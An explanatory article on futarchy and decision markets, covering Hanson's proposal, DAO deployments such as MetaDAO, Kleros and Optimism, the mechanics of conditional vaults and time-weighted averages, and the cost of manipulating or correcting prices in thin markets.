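# Futarchy with real money: what decision markets have shown, and whether they could steer AI development

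## Futarchy and the markets that have tried it

Futarchy is a form of governance in which people choose a goal and market prices determine the means of reaching it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it as a new form of national government in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). No nation has adopted it, but since November 2023 several decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which hold funds on a blockchain and govern them by published rules, have used it with real money to make their own decisions. Companies had been running simpler forecasting markets since the 1990s. An AI developer or a government could in principle use futarchy for decisions such as whether to release a new model, and the DAOs' record is the main evidence on whether that would be wise.

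### Prediction, conditional and decision markets

Suppose a museum that charges for entry is considering making it free, and its members care about attendance. The museum could open a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payouts depend on a future event, so that prices serve as forecasts. A contract might pay one dollar for every thousand visitors next year. If it trades at $110, traders as a group expect about 110,000 visitors.

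The director can't use that price to predict attendance under free entry. The museum needs a conditional market for that, in which trades stand only if a named condition occurs. Otherwise the exchange cancels them and returns everyone's money. Say a trader pays $120 for the same contract in a market that depends on free entry. If the museum drops its charge and 130,000 people come, the trader receives $130 and gains $10. If the museum keeps its charge, the trader gets the $120 back. The trader can gain or lose money only if entry becomes free, so the $120 price is a forecast for that case alone.

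If the museum adds a matching market for keeping the charge, it has a decision market, which is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices inform or settle a choice. If the price were $120 for free entry and $105 for keeping the charge, forecast attendance would be 15,000 higher under free entry. The director might read those prices and still choose something else. But if the members had already voted to make attendance the goal, and the museum's rules required it to choose the higher-priced option, the museum would be practising futarchy on a very small scale.

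### Hanson's proposal

Hanson's 2007 revision of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* is the fullest statement of futarchy. It rests on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they do not gather enough of the information that somebody already has, that speculative markets are the best general institution known for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable.

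Under futarchy, voters would still elect representatives, but the representatives would only define a measure of national welfare and oversee how it is calculated. Hanson calls this measure GDP+. It could start from gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces, and add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness. Traders would bet on how high GDP+ will be if a proposed policy becomes law and if nothing changes. If market prices clearly imply a higher GDP+ with the policy, it becomes law.

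Let W be measured welfare, scaled to lie between zero and one, let N be the new policy, and let Q be the status quo. An asset that pays $W if N becomes law is worth p(N) × E[W | N], where p(N) is the probability that N becomes law and E[W | N] is the welfare traders expect if it does. An asset that pays $1 if N becomes law is worth p(N). Traders exchange the welfare asset for a fraction of the one-dollar asset, and that fraction, the market price, is E[W | N] because p(N) cancels. A matching market gives E[W | Q], and the government adopts N when E[W | N] is clearly greater than E[W | Q].

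Much of the paper concerns what "clearly" should mean and what limits to place on the market. In Hanson's example, anyone could propose a policy for a fee of $100,000 and would receive ten times that amount if it were approved. Approval would require the price difference to average at least twice the gap between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks. Another market could veto the policy if it forecast that the policy would lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later, which would guard against mistakes in today's definition. Courts could strike down policies that violate constitutional rights or substantially change how the government measures welfare.

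Hanson imagines futarchy starting in a company rather than a country. The company's charter would oblige the board to dismiss its chief executive if the stock traded clearly higher in the market conditional on dismissal than in the one conditional on the executive staying. A central bank might come next, with markets on whether to raise, lower or hold interest rates. He describes his work as engineering, meant to show that the idea deserves a prototype.

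Hanson argues that traders should do better than voters mostly because they have better incentives. A single vote almost never changes a policy, so voters have little reason to study policies, and he cites a finding that only 29 percent of American adults could name their member of Congress. In the 2000 draft, he objects that members of expert committees declare their advice without much direct reward for being right, and that they are selected by other experts in the same position. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto on his website, he argues that putting experts in charge would not help either, because they might then do what is good for themselves. A market pays anyone who spots and corrects an error in the price. People who know they are ignorant stay out, and those who are unaware of it lose their money and eventually leave.

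A market therefore does not need a well-informed public. Hanson points to studies of an election market whose traders on the whole showed the usual partisan biases, but where those who posted offers for others to accept had a disproportionate influence on the price. These traders invested twice as much as the rest and made one sixth as many errors. Hanson also cites evidence that betting markets came closer than major polls to US presidential election results in 451 of 596 cases, and that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts.

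These comparisons are evidence that markets forecast well, but much weaker evidence that they would govern well, because in every comparison the traders were predicting outcomes they were not being asked to decide. Hanson also concedes that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions, including the expert committees he wants markets to replace.

### Four distinctions

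For years hardly anyone tried the idea. In *Futarchy Details*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalls a few small trials before MetaDAO, a DAO on the Solana blockchain, began to use futarchy for key decisions and signed up other organisations. The projects that followed have altered his design differently, and two that share the name futarchy may have little else in common. They differ in four ways.

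#### Binding or advisory

A market is binding if its result takes effect by rule, and advisory if someone may ignore it. GnosisDAO, which governs the funds of the prediction-market developer Gnosis, began with advisory markets in November 2020. CoinDesk's *New GnosisDao Bets on 'Futarchy,' a Prediction-Market Governance Model* (2020) quoted a founder as saying the group was "not going all in on futarchy on day 1". GnosisDAO's newer pilot is also advisory, and places market prices beside each proposal on the site where members vote. Kelvin Santos proposed the pilot in *GIP-145* under his online name, kas.eth. He heads the start-up Futarchy Labs, where Hanson is chief scientist. Velora, a DAO behind a service that routes crypto trades, approved a similar advisory trial in *PIP-72* (2025).

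Kleros, a DAO that runs an online arbitration service, sits in between, because its markets can block a proposal to increase the supply of its token but cannot enact one. Under *KIP-76*, anyone who makes such a proposal must show through conditional markets that the token's expected price is no lower if the proposal passes than if it fails. *KIP-84*, a later proposal to lengthen this test, makes explicit that a proposal that fails the test is rejected however the members vote.

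MetaDAO's markets are binding, although some organisations on its platform kept ordinary votes running in parallel, according to *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, an early 2025 review by the crypto firm Galaxy. Whether a market is binding also affects its prices. Hanson warned that prices in advisory markets can mislead when the people deciding know more than the traders.

#### Real or play money

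Optimism, the DAO behind a family of blockchains called the Superchain, used play money for a grants contest in 2025. It gave forecasters free PLAY tokens, with more for people who had a record of involvement in its governance, and offered the best forecasters rewards in its real token, OP. Forecasters did not have to risk any money of their own. Their bets in PLAY decided which five projects would each receive a real grant of 100,000 OP.

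The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the crypto exchange Uniswap, ran a parallel experiment with real deposits. Its *Futarchy Meets Governance* describes the two designs together. A company called Butter operated both.

Hanson thinks play money could work if enough people valued it for bragging rights, and he mentions play-money websites where a handful of traders usually produced good prices. Those sites only made forecasts, though. When a grant depends on the price, an applicant's friend has a reason to push the price up, and with play money they can do so without risking any real money.

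#### Token price or outside metric

A DAO usually has its own token, which trades much like a share in a company. MetaDAO and the Gnosis, Kleros and Velora pilots use the price of that token as the goal. Optimism and Uniswap instead used total value locked (TVL), the value of the assets that users have deposited in a blockchain application. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025), a study of DAOs that fund research, calls the first approach "asset-price" futarchy and the second "KPI-conditional" futarchy, where KPI stands for key performance indicator.

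Token price is convenient because it already exists, no official has to measure it, and traders can hold or sell ordinary tokens as soon as the organisation has decided. In Velora's *PIP-72* discussion, the organisers defend it as the most direct and auditable signal of value, but admit that some proposals, especially uncontroversial ones, may have little effect on it. *Futarchy in decentralized science* rejects token price for young research DAOs because their thinly traded tokens mostly follow sentiment in the wider crypto market.

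In *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024), Alex Hajjar of Butter also warns of a "beauty contest", in which traders bet on what other traders will like and lose sight of underlying value. The point is fair, though Hajjar has a commercial interest in it because Butter builds markets on outside metrics. Outside metrics also have drawbacks, since someone must choose and measure them and traders must wait for the result.

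#### Forecasting an event or choosing an action

An ordinary prediction market, such as Hewlett-Packard's internal market on printer sales or the election contracts on the betting site Polymarket, produces a forecast that anyone can later check against the event. A decision market forecasts the result of each option and adds a rule that turns those prices into a choice, so only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. If the museum drops its charge, nobody learns how many visitors would have paid, and the exchange cancels every trade on that question. A long record of accurate forecasts from ordinary markets is therefore weaker evidence for decision markets than it may look.

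### The main deployments

The table classifies the main deployments by these distinctions. In the last column, "advising" means traders forecast the consequences of a choice someone else makes.

| Deployment | Dates | Force | Traders' money | Goal or quantity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company markets, such as Hewlett-Packard's and Google's | From the 1990s | Advisory | Varies by company | Outside metrics, such as sales | Forecasting |
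| MetaDAO and organisations on its platform | From November 2023 | Binding, in some cases beside an ordinary vote | Real | Token price | Choosing |
| Optimism's grants contest | March to June 2025 | Binding for five grants | Play, with token rewards | Increase in TVL | Choosing |
| Uniswap Foundation's Unichain grants | First round July to August 2025 | Binding for one grant in the first round | Real | TVL | Choosing |
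| Kleros | Markets in use by October 2025 | Binding veto on increases in token supply | Real | Token price | Blocking |
| Velora pilot | Approved October 2025, for six months | Advisory | Real | Token price | Advising |
| Gnosis pilot | Approved February 2026, for nine months | Advisory | Real | Token price | Advising |

Only the Unichain grants combine binding decisions, real money and an outside metric, as Hanson proposed, but their markets were brief. Geer (2025), in *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, announced a first market that would trade for five days, from 7 to 11 July, and award $100,000 to one of four lending services. A second market, planned for August, was to award $400,000 to each of two services.

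### What would count as steering well

The organisers of the recent pilots wrote down their criteria for success in advance. For Velora, Futarchy Labs proposed a minimum of ten traders and $5,000 of trading per market, with 40 traders and $25,000 as the most ambitious level. For Gnosis, kas.eth suggested more than ten users and more than $20,000. These targets are modest, but the number of traders may be the wrong measure. Hanson cites laboratory markets that pooled information well with four traders and $4. In those experiments, the researchers had given the traders the relevant information. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find the information and expect to earn enough from trading to justify the effort.

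A decision market must also withstand people who trade to get the decision they want. Hanson argues that manipulators cannot bias prices on average and may even make them more accurate, since their losses attract better-informed traders. This argument depends on those traders noticing in time and having enough money to correct the price. It would have stronger support if someone with a large stake in the outcome had spent heavily to move a price and other traders had moved it back before the decision. A market that nobody had a reason to manipulate is only a weak test.

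It is harder to show that futarchy leads to better decisions. The Gnosis plan compares average prices in the conditional markets with the token's price in the 24 hours after a decision, and Velora's organisers proposed a similar check after a week. These checks can show whether traders predicted the token's price, but not whether the organisation chose correctly, because nobody can observe what the price would have been under the rejected option. Hanson holds that any institution should be judged against the alternatives in the same situation. Optimism designed its contest along those lines, and its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compares the projects that forecasters chose with those that its Grants Council, a committee, chose from the same list.

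Another measure of success is whether people keep using the markets. The Gnosis plan counts it as a success if members want to keep or extend them. That is reasonable, because people who live with a method learn things about it that accuracy scores don't measure. But organisations also try new things for publicity, and one participant in the Velora discussion backed the pilot partly because futarchy attracts attention. Continued use is therefore stronger evidence once the novelty has gone, and strongest when a market has overruled people who could abolish it and they have still kept it.

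## How trades become a decision

MetaDAO runs futarchy through programs on the Solana blockchain. The programs hold traders' money, open two markets for each proposal and compare the average prices. If the result favours the proposal, they allow the payment or other action it requests. The fullest list of current settings is in *MetaDAO*, an independent guide for developers that gives 21 May 2026 as the date of its last check against the live programs. MetaDAO's own release notes, *Releases*, confirm the 3% passing threshold and the delayed start of averaging. For other figures, such as the lower threshold for proposals from an organisation's own team, the guide is the main evidence. Organisations on the platform can choose their own values.

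### From a proposal to two markets

Suppose a small DAO has 30 million tokens that trade at about $1 each, and someone proposes paying a contractor to build a feature. The proposer submits a description and the exact transaction that would make the payment. Token holders can then stake tokens on the draft to show support. Once the stake reaches a minimum, typically between 200,000 and 1.5 million tokens, anyone can open the markets. Stakers risk nothing, because the programs don't lock their tokens or confiscate any if the proposal fails. The minimum keeps out spam, but a small holder with a good idea needs larger holders to back it.

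Nobody can reverse a completed trade on a blockchain, so MetaDAO needs another way to cancel trades if their condition does not occur. It uses a conditional vault, a program that issues two tokens for each one deposited. One is redeemable only if the proposal passes, and the other only if it fails. A deposit of $100 in USDC, a digital currency worth a dollar, becomes 100 pass dollars and 100 fail dollars, and a deposit of 100 of the DAO's tokens becomes 100 pass tokens and 100 fail tokens. Someone who keeps both versions always gets the deposit back.

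Traders exchange pass tokens for pass dollars in the pass market, and fail tokens for fail dollars in the fail market. The pass price is therefore what they would pay for the DAO's token if the contractor is hired, and the fail price is what they would pay if the contractor is not hired. The ordinary token keeps trading elsewhere.

The ordinary price would be a poor substitute for the fail price because it already reflects the chance that the proposal passes. If the pass price is $1.05, the fail price is $1.00 and traders see an 80% chance of passing, the ordinary token should trade at about $1.04. Comparing $1.05 with $1.04 would suggest that the contractor adds 1% to the token's value, when traders expect 5%. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* gives this as the reason for having a separate fail market. In *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that the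 market's estimate of the chance of passing can be calculated from the three prices. In this example, it is the $0.04 gap between the ordinary and fail prices divided by the $0.05 gap between the pass and fail prices, or 80%.

### How a sceptic trades

For example, a trader might have 1,000 tokens and $1,000 and think the contractor would be a waste of money. The pass price is $1.05 and the fail price is $1.00. The trader expects the token to be worth $0.95 if the proposal passes and $1.05 if it fails.

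The trader deposits everything in the vault and receives 1,000 each of pass tokens, fail tokens, pass dollars and fail dollars. The token looks overpriced in the pass market, so the trader sells all 1,000 pass tokens for 1,050 pass dollars. It looks underpriced in the fail market, so the trader spends the 1,000 fail dollars on another 1,000 fail tokens. The table leaves out fees and the effect of these trades on prices.

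| | If the proposal passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional holdings that count | 2,050 pass dollars | 2,000 fail tokens |
| What the vault returns | $2,050 | 2,000 ordinary tokens |
| Value if the trader's forecast is right | $2,050 | $2,100 |
| Value if the trader had not traded | $1,950 | $2,050 |
| Gain from trading | $100 | $50 |

If the proposal passes, the 2,000 fail tokens become worthless. This costs the trader nothing, because the fail dollars that paid for half of them would have become worthless too. If the proposal fails, the sale of pass tokens has no effect, and the trader keeps the 1,000 original tokens plus the 1,000 bought in the fail market. The vault in effect cancels the trades in one market, but the trades in the other carry real risk. If the proposal passes and the token rises to $1.15, the trader will have sold too cheaply and will be $100 worse off than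 someone who did nothing.

Both trades work against the proposal, since selling lowers the pass price and buying raises the fail price. *Security Peer Review* (Reith, Slusallek and Lambertz, 2024), an audit of MetaDAO's code, describes the opposite case, in which a supporter buys pass tokens and sells fail tokens. Traders don't have to act in both markets. A sceptic who thinks $1.00 is the right fail price has no reason to buy fail tokens.

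A sceptic with only dollars is in a weaker position, because the vault gives them pass dollars but no pass tokens to sell. They could buy ordinary tokens for about $1.04, deposit them and sell the pass versions for $1.05, but they would earn only a cent per token if the proposal passed, however far the price then fell. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that such markets rely too heavily on existing holders to sell against bad proposals. Those holders may like the organisation enough to keep their tokens through a mildly harmful decision.

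### Averages

Trading normally lasts three days. The programs ignore prices in the first 24 hours and then calculate a time-weighted average price (TWAP) for each market. If a price stays at p₁ for time t₁, then at p₂ for time t₂, and so on, the average is

(p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …) ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + …).

An ordinary proposal passes if its average pass price is at least 3% above its average fail price. If the fail price stays at $1.00, the contractor's proposal needs an average pass price of $1.03.

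A late price move therefore has little effect on the decision. Suppose the fail price is $1.00 and the pass price is $1.01 for the first 46 of the 48 hours that count. Someone then buys enough to hold the pass price at $1.20 until the end. The average pass price is still only about $1.02, so the proposal fails. The buyer would have had to hold the price at $1.49 for those two hours to bring the average to $1.03.

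If the programs only averaged prices, a brief spike could still distort the result. One minute at $100 would raise a 48-hour average by more than three cents, enough to pass this proposal. The programs therefore limit how far the recorded price can move at each update. With a five-cent limit, a jump from $1.01 to $100 would be recorded as $1.06. The code that Reith and his co-auditors examined also spaced its readings at least a minute apart, so a price that spiked and fell back within seconds could have little effect.

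The same arithmetic applies to honest trades based on late news. Say the pass price is $1.06 for 46 hours, then falls to $0.70 when traders learn that the contractor is bankrupt. The average is still almost $1.05, so the proposal passes. A long averaging period protects the decision from sudden manipulation, but it also makes the decision less responsive to late news.

Averaging also gives quiet hours as much weight as busy ones. In MetaDAO's vote on whether to build Futard.io, a site for launching tokens, Delphi Digital observed that prices barely moved until near the end. Someone could exploit the equal weighting by trading early, before others were paying attention. If averaging covered all 72 hours, a pass price of $1.15 on the first day and $1.00 on the next two would average $1.05. The proposal would pass even though, for the last two days, traders had priced it as adding no value.

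MetaDAO added the delay before averaging in March 2025 to stop people from creating proposals and manipulating them before anyone noticed. With a 24-hour delay, the average in that example is $1.00 and the proposal fails. Spark's *Decentralizing Decision Markets on Idea Coins v1 Proposal* (2026) uses the same 24-hour warm-up and 48-hour average, and Combinator, another futarchy platform on Solana, has a warm-up and a limit on movements in the recorded price. The delay helps only if traders notice the proposal on the first day, because the second day counts for half the average even if few people trade.

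### Thresholds

The 3% margin keeps an organisation from spending money because of a small, accidental price difference. Combinator has no such margin. It allows up to six options and chooses the one with the highest average. This suits a choice among rival plans, but a trivial difference can decide the result.

A margin causes useful but modest proposals to fail. The example DAO is worth about $30 million, so a 3% margin is about $900,000. A proposal that would add $200,000 to its value after costs should raise the token price by only 0.7%, and it would fail even if every trader priced it correctly. This is probably a common problem, since Alea Research, a crypto research firm, notes that most proposals concern mundane matters with little effect on the token price. If the margin is fixed, anyone trying to buy a decision also knows exactly what price they must maintain.

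Proposals sponsored by the organisation's team have a threshold of minus 3%, so they pass unless the average pass price is more than 3% below the average fail price. This lets the team do routine work without proving that each task will raise the token's price, while traders can still block proposals they consider clearly harmful. But it also lets the team pass a proposal that traders expect to destroy almost $900,000 of value.

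The two thresholds leave a wide range of prices in which the sponsor determines the outcome. If the fail price is $1.00, a proposal whose pass price averages anywhere from $0.97 up to $1.03 passes if the team sponsors it and fails if an outsider submits it. If most proposals have small effects, many will fall in that range, and the market will serve mainly as a veto on the team's proposals and a barrier to everyone else's.

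### Execution

When trading ends, anyone can send the transaction that closes the proposal. The program compares the averages, records the result and sets which tokens the vault will redeem. If the proposal has passed, the payment attached to it becomes executable through Squads, a service for shared blockchain wallets, without a manager's approval. The programs can guarantee the payment, but not that the contractor will do the work.

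A proposal closes only when someone sends the transaction to close it, which may be after the deadline. Reith and his co-auditors found that price averaging continued until the proposal closed, so a large price move after the deadline could in theory reverse a narrow result. MetaDAO accepted that risk in 2024. Anyone who likes the result at the deadline has a reason to close the proposal promptly, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

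People can also override this process. MetaDAO's *Token Transparency Filing*, from May 2026, describes a wallet controlled by several people who can cancel or remove proposals and upgrade the programs. It presents the powers to cancel and remove proposals as a backstop for when proposals or teams cannot otherwise execute, and says MetaDAO plans to abolish these controls eventually.

### How the design changed

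The main changes since the launch answered particular faults in the averages, the vault and the supply of money for trading.

| Date | Change | Problem or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First version, with an order book and a 5% threshold | To put futarchy into practice |
| April 2024 | Threshold cut to 3%; recorded prices move in steps of $5, not 1%; traders can merge pass and fail tokens | Inaccurate averages; money tied up when several proposals ran at once |
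| May 2024 | Automated market makers replace the order book; each proposal controls only its own vaults | Too few offers to trade; one proposal could settle another |
| March 2025 | Averaging starts after a delay; each proposal keeps its own trading period | Early manipulation; rule changes that could affect a live proposal |
| July 2025 | All proposals execute through Squads | A single route for carrying out decisions |
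| Late 2025 | The Futarchy AMM lends a project's own liquidity to its decision markets | Thin markets for proposals |

In the first version, the recorded price started from a default of $1 and could move by only 1% per update, so it would have needed more than 460 updates to reach $100. Changing the default to $100 and the step to $5 let it follow real prices much sooner. MetaDAO described the new step as more accurate and harder to manipulate.

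The vault's fault was more alarming. Every proposal in a DAO shared the same authority to settle vaults, so someone could have written a proposal whose action was to declare another passed or failed, regardless of the other's market prices. The auditors rated this medium severity, and MetaDAO fixed it by giving each proposal its own authority.

#### From order books to automated market makers

The early markets used an order book, in which traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices and wait for someone to accept. Estimating a token's value in two hypothetical futures is hard, and anyone who posts a firm offer risks losing money to someone who knows more. Reith and his co-auditors report that the order-book version lacked liquidity, meaning money available to trade against.

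An automated market maker (AMM) always quotes a price. MetaDAO's version holds two assets and keeps the product of their quantities constant when people trade. Suppose a pool for the contractor's proposal holds 100,000 pass tokens and 105,000 pass dollars, which gives a price of $1.05. If the sceptic sells 1,000 pass tokens, the pool ends with 101,000 pass tokens and about 103,960 pass dollars. The sceptic receives about 1,040 pass dollars instead of the 1,050 in the simplified example, and the price falls to $1.03.

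If the fail pool holds 100,000 fail tokens and 100,000 fail dollars, spending 1,000 fail dollars there raises the fail price to $1.02. The two trades cut the gap between the markets from 5% to 0.9%. A pool keeps trading possible at all times, but if the pool is small, a modest trade can change the result.

From May 2024, the proposer also had to supply the pools' first tokens and dollars and leave them there until the decision. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* describes this deposit as a protection against spam. The deposit also made proposals hard to afford for people without much money, and it exposed the proposer to losses whenever better-informed traders bought from the pool at too low a price or sold to it at too high a price.

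#### The Futarchy AMM

The Futarchy AMM, which MetaDAO introduced in the last quarter of 2025, uses the organisation's money instead. Umbra was the first project to launch with it, and put some of the funds from its token sale in the pool (Pine Analytics, *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*). People trade the ordinary token there between decisions. When a proposal goes live, half the pool's liquidity moves into the decision markets. That half can supply both markets at once because the vault turns each token into a pass token and a fail token, and each dollar into a pass dollar and a fail dollar.

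This is the most useful of the changes, because a proposal can now have a working market even if its author isn't wealthy. MetaDAO's own pool held about $2 million in May 2026, so roughly $1 million could support each decision. But the ordinary market has less liquidity for three days, and the organisation bears the pools' losses to informed traders. Those losses effectively subsidise research into the proposal, which may be worth the money. However, the subsidy depends on the size of the pool, so a small project gets little of it even when its decision is important. Hanson's *Futarchy Liquidity Details* also proposes subsidising market makers, but lets the amount of liquidity vary during a decision.

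MetaDAO charges 0.5% on trades in the Futarchy AMM. The fee raises revenue and makes it more expensive to fake activity by trading back and forth. It also makes correcting very small price errors unprofitable.

### Markets that wait for a result

Once a MetaDAO proposal closes, the vault returns ordinary tokens or dollars, and nobody measures whether the decision worked. In the worked example, the sceptic's $100 gain depends on the token falling to $0.95, not directly on the quality of the contractor's feature. If other traders keep overrating the feature, the sceptic can be right about it and still lose money.

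Markets on outside metrics, such as Optimism's and Uniswap's grant markets, pay traders according to a measured outcome instead. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* describes futarchy as a system in which each policy has a date for comparing its results with a chosen measure of success. A project shown at ETHGlobal, a series of programming contests, applies this to a blockchain treasury. After the winning option takes effect, an automated data source reads the treasury's balance at a set time and pays traders accordingly.

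When contracts pay out on a measured outcome, traders have a reason to study what the organisation cares about, but their money is tied up until the result is known. In the museum example, a trader who pays $120 for a contract on next year's attendance must wait a year. If they could earn 5% elsewhere, they give up $6 by waiting, so they have little reason to correct a pricing error smaller than that. MetaDAO, by contrast, returns traders' deposits after about three days.

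Alea Research argues that the lack of a settlement date makes MetaDAO favour proposals that move the token price quickly. This is true if most buyers care only about the next few weeks. But buyers may pay more today for a benefit they expect in several years, and a patient trader can keep the tokens until it arrives. A market on a measured outcome doesn't depend on how far ahead buyers look, but it leaves out any benefit that arrives after its settlement date.

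## Who trades and how much money is behind a decision

MetaDAO's programs compare the average pass and fail prices the same way whether five people or five thousand traded. How trustworthy the result is depends on who traded, what they knew and how much money it would have taken to move the price.

### Participation on MetaDAO

When MetaDAO launched in November 2023, 94 people received almost 94% of the tokens in circulation, according to its filing on Blockworks' *Token Transparency* pages, where crypto projects publish disclosures. The two founders received the rest.

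Galaxy counted 62 decisions in nine organisations, including MetaDAO, by March 2025. Since May 2024, when automated market makers replaced the order book, traders had made 10,318 swaps (trades against a pool) worth $2.26 million in total, or about $219 each. Galaxy reported an average of 246 swaps per decision, which implies about 42 decisions in that period, with about $54,000 of trading on each.

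Trading was uneven across decisions. Records for 16 decisions from the order-book period show $1.59 million in trades, an average of $99,000 per decision, but the median was only about $28,000. Two proposals to sell or issue MetaDAO tokens to a particular buyer accounted for 57% of the total, while a proposal to upgrade the software drew $10.

A few wallets also did most of the trading. In the first weeks of the AMM markets, in May and June 2024, about 80 wallets traded, and the busiest ten accounted for more than 60% of the money traded. One person can own several wallets, so the real concentration may have been higher. Blockworks' *MetaDAO* dashboard charts the number of traders in each organisation's markets, but only for paying subscribers. Anyone else has to count wallets on the blockchain to find out whether the number of traders has grown.

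Sanctum, a large DAO on Solana, is the main exception. It drew 1,648 participants over four decisions, more than either Lido or Ethereum Name Service, two other DAOs, attracted in all of 2024. Galaxy warns that many of them may have been hoping for an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to people who have used a service. That hope would give them a reason to make a small trade without studying the proposal.

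Galaxy also compares MetaDAO with Uniswap and the lending service Aave, where the average proposal in 2024 drew more than 600 votes, each backed by over $450,000 of tokens. It infers from MetaDAO's small swaps that smaller participants are gaining influence, but this does not follow, because one large trader can make many small swaps. The comparison also makes ordinary voting look better than it should, because voters keep their tokens whatever happens, while traders can lose money.

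Galaxy has interests that could bias its reporting. Its affiliates may own tokens in the projects it covers or lend to them, and its *Why Futarchy Matters* argues for futarchy. In June 2026 the company opened a desk that offers large investors derivatives on prediction markets, according to Bloomberg's *Galaxy Establishes Prediction Market OTC Derivatives Desk* (2026). Galaxy's counts come from public blockchain records, so these interests are more likely to affect its interpretation than its totals.

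Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics. Over the same period, the number of organisations launched through MetaDAO grew from two to eight, the price of MetaDAO's token rose more than fivefold early in the fourth quarter, and the Futarchy AMM gave proposals more liquidity. Pine's report is promotional in tone and does not give the number of decisions behind the $3.6 million. The increase may therefore have come more from extra proposals and larger pools than from better-informed traders.

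Decision markets were still a small part of the trading. The Futarchy AMM earned about $1.36 million in fees that quarter. If the fee was already 0.5%, people traded about $270 million there, and only one dollar in 75 was traded in decision markets. MetaDAO keeps the whole fee, so it profits from volume whether or not the traders are informed.

Public figures for 2026 cover the money these markets govern better than the money people trade in them. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October, estimates that the markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of $2.3 million each. MetaDAO's revenue fell by almost 80% in the first quarter, to $556,000, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. Most of that revenue comes from trading fees, so trading probably fell sharply too, and late 2025 may have been a peak.

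### The cost of moving a price

Volume is the total of past trades, but someone who wants to correct or distort a price cares more about depth, the amount of money needed to move the price by a given percentage. In an automated market maker that keeps the product of its two holdings constant, the size of the pool determines depth.

Suppose the pass pool holds X tokens and Y dollars, so the price is Y/X. A trader who adds Δ dollars leaves Y + Δ dollars and XY/(Y + Δ) tokens in the pool. The new price is

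(Y + Δ)² ÷ XY,

which is the old price multiplied by (1 + Δ/Y)². To raise the price by a fraction d, the trader needs (1 + Δ/Y)² = 1 + d, and therefore

Δ = Y(√(1 + d) − 1).

With Y = $100,000 and d = 3%, this comes to about $1,490 before fees. If the pass and fail prices start out equal, that is enough to raise the pass price to MetaDAO's passing threshold.

The money needed to raise the price of pass tokens may not be enough to keep it there, because the average price over 48 hours has to reach the threshold and anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell. If other traders are willing to sell $200,000 of pass tokens at $1.03, the buyer needs another $200,000 to hold the price.

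The buyer also doesn't lose everything they spend, because they receive tokens for it. If the proposal passes and the tokens are worth $1.00, someone who paid $200,000 for them at $1.03 loses about $5,800. In the same case, the buyer who spent $1,490 because nobody sold loses about $22 plus fees. If the proposal fails, the vault cancels the trades. The formula gives the least capital an attacker needs. The cost of holding a price depends on how much money other people are ready to bet against it, and nobody can work that out from the size of the pool.

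### What an informed trader can earn

The same arithmetic limits the reward for correcting a price. If the pass price is 3% too low, an informed trader can correct it by spending $1,490, but each purchase raises the price of the next, so the average gain is only about half the gap. The profit is Y(√(1 + d) − 1)², which is again about $22. The table gives the profit for other cases, assuming the proposal passes and the trader is right.

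| Dollars in the pool | Price error | Money needed to correct it | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3% | $1,490 | $22 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $4,880 | $238 |
| $500,000 | 3% | $7,440 | $111 |
| $500,000 | 10% | $24,400 | $1,190 |

The $500,000 rows use roughly the amount that MetaDAO's own decision markets could draw on in May 2026. Few people would study a proposal for several days to earn $111. They could earn more if other people traded badly and kept pushing the price back to the wrong level, but a proposal to hire a contractor does not attract many casual bettors. Large prediction markets do have a supply of people who trade badly. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that New York City Council investigators found disproportionately large net losses in individual accounts compared with institutional ones.

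A decision market doesn't attract many experts either. If a company is choosing between two product plans, the people with useful knowledge are its employees, a few advisers and perhaps some competitors. Much of what they know is private, such as the company's finances or the abilities of its team. The company could publish this information to help outside traders, but its rivals would read it too.

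A trader who does have good information still bears the risk of everything else that moves the token's price. In July 2026, according to Blockworks Research, MetaDAO's token reached $7.20 after a Korean exchange listed it and fell below $5.00 the same day. That 30% fall was ten times the passing threshold. Someone who had correctly judged that a proposal would add 3% to the token's value could easily have lost money. Traders could in theory remove this risk by borrowing ordinary tokens and selling them, but small tokens are often hard to borrow.

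The vault may also cancel the trade, so a trader who thinks a proposal has an even chance of passing should expect only half the profit in the table from buying in the pass market. The problem is worse for someone who discovers that a popular proposal would do serious harm, because if their selling causes the proposal to fail, they earn nothing in the pass market from the discovery.

Large holders have a much stronger incentive. Someone who owns 5% of a DAO worth $30 million gains $45,000 if the right decision raises its value by 3%, which is about 2,000 times what an outsider can earn by correcting a 3% error in the $100,000 pool. Such markets may therefore depend mainly on existing owners. But every owner benefits from the right decision, whoever does the research, so each has a reason to leave it to someone else. Voters have the same problem, which Hanson argued markets would solve through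 trading profits.

### Minimum viable liquidity

How much liquidity would bring informed traders in? *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by a former trader in Kalshi's in-house market-making operation, proposes a simple test. The reward for correcting a price is roughly the size of the error multiplied by the amount someone can trade before the error disappears. An informed person will take part only if this reward exceeds the cost of expertise, meaning the least they would accept for their research and time. It follows that

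minimum viable liquidity = cost of expertise ÷ price gap.

Below this level, the essay argues, the price is noise, and above it more liquidity adds nothing to accuracy.

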